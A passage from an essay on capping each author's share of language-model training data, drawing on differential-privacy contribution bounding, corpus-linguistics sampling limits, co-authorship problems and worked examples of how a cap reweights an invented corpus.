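These studies measure institutions, which aren't single authors the way a novelist is. Li and colleagues' dataset combines hundreds of outlets that disagree with each other and employ many writers. Even a single outlet such as the BBC publishes work by people with different views.

The scripted articles come closer to having a single author, because one government wrote the scripts and decided what the newspapers would print. But the articles appeared in many newspapers, and parts of them appear on millions of web pages, most of which are outside known government and news sites. A developer who looked only at names and web addresses would see many small contributors. To limit the government's weight, the developer would have to trace the wording back to its source, as Waight and colleagues did, and then decide whether a page that quotes two paragraphs of a script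 should count toward the government's total or that of the page's writer.

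## Caps on the author

A developer can directly limit how much each author supplies if the data record who wrote each text. Some researchers in machine learning do this to protect privacy, and some in corpus linguistics, which studies language through large collections of text, do it to keep one writer's habits from being mistaken for those of a whole language.

### Contribution bounding

Differential privacy mathematically guarantees that a model would have come out nearly the same without some part of its training data. In the user-level version, that part is everything one person contributed. Adding or removing that data can make any training outcome at most e^ε times as likely, plus a small allowance called δ. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee.

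To provide it, the training program has to limit what each person can add, a step called contribution bounding. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, describe a procedure for models that predict the next word on a phone keyboard:

1. Group the training examples by user.
2. Give each user the weight min(n/ŵ, 1), where n is the user's number of examples and ŵ is a cap that the engineers choose.
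3. In each round, pick users at random, all with the same probability.
4. Train a copy of the model briefly on each picked user's data alone, and record how its parameters change. This change is the user's update.
5. If an update is longer than a limit S, shrink it to length S. This is called clipping.
6. Average the updates by weight, add random noise, and apply the result to the shared model.

A user's weight grows in proportion to their number of examples up to the cap, ŵ, and is constant above it. If ŵ is 100 examples, a user with 10 has a weight of 0.1, a user with 50 has 0.5, and everyone with 100 or more has 1.

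Clipping comes closer to limiting influence, because it caps how far any one user can move the model in a round. In the most accurate private setting that McMahan and colleagues report, the clipping limit S is 15 and each round averages about 5,000 users, so one user can shift the average by at most 15/5,000, or 0.003. The noise added to each parameter is about as large, which hides any one person's effect. A developer who only wanted to limit each author's influence could leave out the noise.

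### What the limits cost

McMahan and colleagues tested the procedure on Reddit posts grouped by author. They wanted "to limit the contribution of any one author to the final model", so they cut heavy users to 1,600 tokens each. They also dropped users with fewer tokens, because those with very little text slowed the experiments. This left 763,430 users, each with exactly 1,600 tokens and equal weight.

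The model without privacy protection predicted the next word correctly 17.62% of the time, compared with an estimated 17.49% for the private model, whose ε was 4.6. Private training needed about 60 times as much computation, mainly because each round had to average over many more users to dilute the noise. Both models learned from the same shortened posts, so the gap of 0.13 percentage points doesn't include any accuracy lost by limiting heavy users to 1,600 tokens.

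Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit!*, come closer to measuring that downside. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (125 million parameters) on 240,173 emails from the energy company Enron. The median sender had 2 emails and the most prolific had 5,049, about 2% of the total. Some of those may be copies, because the study made a separate record for each person copied on an email. They tried limits of 2, 5 and 10 emails per sender.

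They compared two ways of applying a limit. In the first, they chose each sender's emails before training and used the same ones throughout. In the second, they drew a new sample whenever a sender came up in training. The table gives perplexity, so lower is better. The noise in the last two columns corresponds to an ε of 8.

| Emails per sender | Fixed choice, no noise | New samples, no noise | Fixed choice, with noise | New samples, with noise |
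|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.00 | 22.87 | 30.13 | 30.12 |
| 5 | 19.88 | 19.67 | 28.74 | 30.29 |
| 10 | 19.53 | 18.64 | 28.51 | 29.87 |

Most of the loss comes from the noise. Without noise, lowering the limit on a fixed choice of emails from 10 per sender to 5 raised perplexity by only 2%, while lowering it to 2 raised perplexity by 18%. With about 18,000 senders, a limit of 2 keeps at most 15% of the emails, so the model may have done worse simply because it had less training data. In a separate table, ordinary fine-tuning with the same settings and no stated limit scores 19.05. If that run used all the emails, a limit of 10 barely affected performance.

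Both methods were stricter than a cap. One used a fixed number of emails from each sender, repeating emails from senders who had too few. The other averaged within each sender, so someone with one email counted as much as someone with 5,049. The test may also have favored models trained without these limits. If the test emails were as skewed toward heavy senders as the raw data, a model trained mostly on heavy senders would score well partly because it had learned their habits.

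These were small models, and no published pretraining run for a large language model seems to have limited text by author. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) comes closest. It describes runs of 128,000 steps with 1,024 examples per step, and suggests interpreting them as training on a fixed number of users with endless text from each. Under that interpretation, the data budget is the number of people, and more text from the same people doesn't enlarge it. The runs didn't test a limit on real authors.

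Practical advice favors loose limits. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to producing artificial training data with differential privacy, recommends considering more than one example per user because a larger, more varied dataset needs less noise for the same protection.

### Limits in corpus linguistics

Linguists limited authors for a reason closer to the concern about pretraining. The British National Corpus (BNC) contains about 100 million words of late twentieth-century British English, nine tenths of it written. According to the *BNC User Reference Guide*, the builders took no extract longer than 45,000 words from any book. When they chose bestsellers and prize-winning books, they also took no more than 120,000 words from any one author, enough for three extracts of the usual length.

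According to the British National Corpus website, sampling allows the 100-million-word corpus to include more texts and avoids "over-representing idiosyncratic texts". Without sampling, a novelist's favorite phrases could look like common English.

The builders also considered weighting books by popularity, because they wanted the corpus to reflect what people read as well as what people write. But a few books sell in huge numbers and most sell very few copies, so choosing texts in proportion to sales would have left little variety. They used sales mainly to choose between books on the same subject.

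A historical corpus of English from 1710 to 1920 also has a cap of 200,000 words per author, with several texts by an author preferred to one long one, according to *Basic structure of the corpus* by VARIENG, a research group at the University of Helsinki. The corpus has 15 million words by 120 authors, an average of 125,000 each, so no author has more than 1.6 times the average.

These limits can't be scaled up in proportion for the web. The British National Corpus's limit of 120,000 words per author is 0.12% of the corpus. The same share of Beam's training data would be about 29 billion tokens, far more than anyone could write in a lifetime. To restrict individuals in a corpus of that size, a developer would need to limit the amount of text from each author, or each author's share of the text on a narrow subject.

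### Why web corpora have no author limit

Even people who choose texts by hand often don't know enough about the authors. The *BNC User Reference Guide* calls its author information "very patchy". Texts with a single named author make up 49% of the written words, those with several named authors 39%, and those by organizations 7%. The author of the remaining 4% is unknown. Chua and colleagues' second dataset, a collection of book summaries, didn't include the authors' names. They used each book as the unit instead, so they limited the material about each book but not the total about one novelist's books.

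Most web pages have no reliable record of the author. A page may have no byline, or only a nickname or the name of the site's administrator. Two people may share a name, and one person may use several. The name on an article may also belong to someone who merely posted it.

Works with several authors cause a different problem, even if the names are accurate. Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025) studied it with arXiv abstracts in *It's My Data Too*. A paper counted in full toward each author's limit, so the program could keep it only if none of them had already reached the limit. A student could therefore lose their only paper because a professor who co-wrote it had reached the limit.

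No known method can always quickly find the largest set of papers that stays within such a limit. Ganesh and colleagues used a simple approximation, going through the papers in order of author count, fewest first, and keeping each one that still fit. This kept 370,019 of 1.7 million papers with a limit of two per author and 475,831 with a limit of three. An exact solver found only about 1.3% more, so the limit itself caused nearly all of the loss.

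The rule also favored papers with few authors, and a small language model trained on the papers it kept did noticeably worse than one trained on the same number of random papers. Papers with more authors than the median were at least as useful for training as a random selection. A per-author cap can therefore remove better text as a side effect of how it counts joint work.

Counting a joint work in full against every author's allowance makes sense for privacy, because the work may reveal something about each of them. A developer who only wanted to limit each author's weight could divide the work among them instead, so that a 200-token abstract by four people would use 50 tokens of each person's allowance. This would reduce the bias against teams, although authors could fit more text within their allowances by adding friends' names.

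Computing the limit for a huge dataset is probably easier than identifying who owns each record. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (Cohen-Addad, Epasto and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that many computers can run at once. In each round, every owner proposes as many records as their remaining allowance permits, normally in a random order that all owners share. A record enters the dataset only if all of its owners propose it. The paper includes no experiments, and the method requires a list of each record's owners, which web corpora lack.

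Institutional authors are harder to count than co-authors. A limit on each byline would treat everyone who relayed the Chinese government's scripted articles as a separate author.

An author can also get around the limit by opening more accounts. The Reddit data that McMahan and colleagues used links each post to an account, but one person can have many accounts. Even differential privacy gives little protection against this. Under the basic rule for groups that Chua and colleagues cite, a guarantee of ε for one unit becomes kε for k units. If ε is 1, and leaving aside δ, one account can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, but for 20 accounts the bound is about 485 million times. Clipping has the same weakness because it limits each account separately, so all 20 can push the model in the same direction.

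### The four contributors under an author cap

Suppose a developer removes duplicates from the invented corpus and then keeps at most 2,000 tokens per author. The essayists lose nothing, since each wrote exactly 2,000 tokens. The blogger drops from 1,000,000 tokens to 2,000. How much of the campaign remains depends on how many authors the developer counts it as.

| Contributor | Share before the cap | Campaign counted as 1 author | Campaign counted as 20 authors | Campaign counted as 300 authors |
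|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 essayists | 55.5% | 99.8% | 97.9% | 76.8% |
| One blogger | 27.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.08% |
| One press release | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.03% |
| One campaign | 16.7% | 0.1% | 2.0% | 23.1% |

If the developer identifies every author correctly, the blogger and the campaign each get the same weight as one essayist. No other rule applied to this corpus limits both so tightly. If the developer mistakes the campaign's 20 sites for 20 authors, the campaign gets 20 times an essayist's weight, still far below its original share.

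If the campaign uses 300 invented names, it keeps all 600,000 of its tokens. Its share is then higher than it would be without a cap, because the cap removes nearly all of the blogger's tokens but none of the campaign's. Inventing 300 names is little extra work for someone who has already written 2,000 messages.

The author cap also doesn't replace deduplication. If the developer skipped deduplication and listed each of the 500 reposting sites as the author of its copy of the press release, every copy would fit within its site's allowance. With the campaign counted as one author, the release's share of the corpus would rise from 10% to 16.6%.

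### Whether prolific authors should be limited

The main argument for a cap is that someone who writes a lot is not necessarily right and is still only one person. Suppose that most essayists oppose a new dam, and that one blogger who supports it has written as much as 500 of them. Under equal weight per token, the blogger counts as much as those 500 people. The blogger may know more about dams, but may also have more free time, stronger feelings or an employer who pays for posts, and we can't tell which from the number of posts. The argument matters most on subjects with few writers.

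A cap would make the corpus represent writers more evenly, which isn't the same as representing the general population. The *BNC User Reference Guide* points out that few people write for publication. Those who write nothing have no weight under any of these rules, and a thousand people who choose to write about a dam are not a random sample of those who would live near it. Equal weight per author also ignores readership, even though a widely read author may be a better guide to what people believe than a thousand authors with no readers.

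A common worry about author caps is that they would discard expert writing, since prolific writers are often experts. A limit of 2,000 tokens might keep only one or two of a specialist's 300 articles on a rare disease, but every short comment from people who know little about it. However, volume is a poor test of expertise, because spammers and cranks also write a lot. A developer who can recognize expert text by other means can give its authors a higher limit.

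That reply works better for opinions than for facts. The specialist's hundredth article may describe a symptom that nobody else has recorded, adding knowledge rather than more support for the same view. A cap would suit arguments about the dam better than medical reference material, but a developer would have to separate opinions from facts, and many texts contain both.

A cap also discards usable text. In the invented corpus, the cap removes 44% of the tokens left after deduplication, all of them from texts that aren't copies. On Smashwords, the top tenth of authors wrote 59% of the free words, and cutting each of these authors to the average for everyone else would remove more than half of all the free words. Developers who are short of good text would be reluctant to accept that loss.

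Developers could lower the weight of a prolific author's tokens instead of deleting them. If each of the blogger's million tokens had a weight of 1/500, the blogger would have the same 0.1% share and every post would stay in the corpus. This wastes computation on tokens that barely affect training, as happens with long texts when every document has equal weight. Drawing a new sample of the author's text in each pass would avoid most of that waste, and in the Enron tests without noise, new samples did better than a fixed choice at every limit. But pretraining often makes only a few passes over its data, so most of the blogger's posts would still go unused.

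Another objection is that the cap puts people who always use one name at a disadvantage to those who use many, as the campaign's rise to 23.1% illustrates. Still, most prolific authors probably give no thought to training data, so even a cap that is easy to evade would limit them. If developers announced the cap, though, more people would have a reason to publish under several names. Semantic deduplication could catch some of the campaign's messages regardless of the names used, but it might also delete texts by people who independently agree.

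Privacy may be the most serious objection. A cap works best if the developer can link everything a person has written, including posts under pseudonyms. A file of those links could expose a whistleblower or a patient on a health forum, and it would be valuable to anyone who stole it. Ganesh and colleagues face a similar problem with photographs, because a program would have to identify faces before it could limit how often each person appears. They suggest that a weaker rule may be preferable in such cases.

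A developer could avoid most of this danger by limiting each account within a single site. The program could replace account names with random codes, count the tokens for each code, and delete the codes after choosing the text. The developer would not need to identify anyone or link accounts across sites. The limit could also help the people it covers, since Cohen-Addad and colleagues describe contribution bounding as a way to reduce memorization. But like a cap on websites, it would not limit the total from an author who uses many sites. Limiting that total would require linking the author's accounts across sites, which is what makes the cap dangerous.
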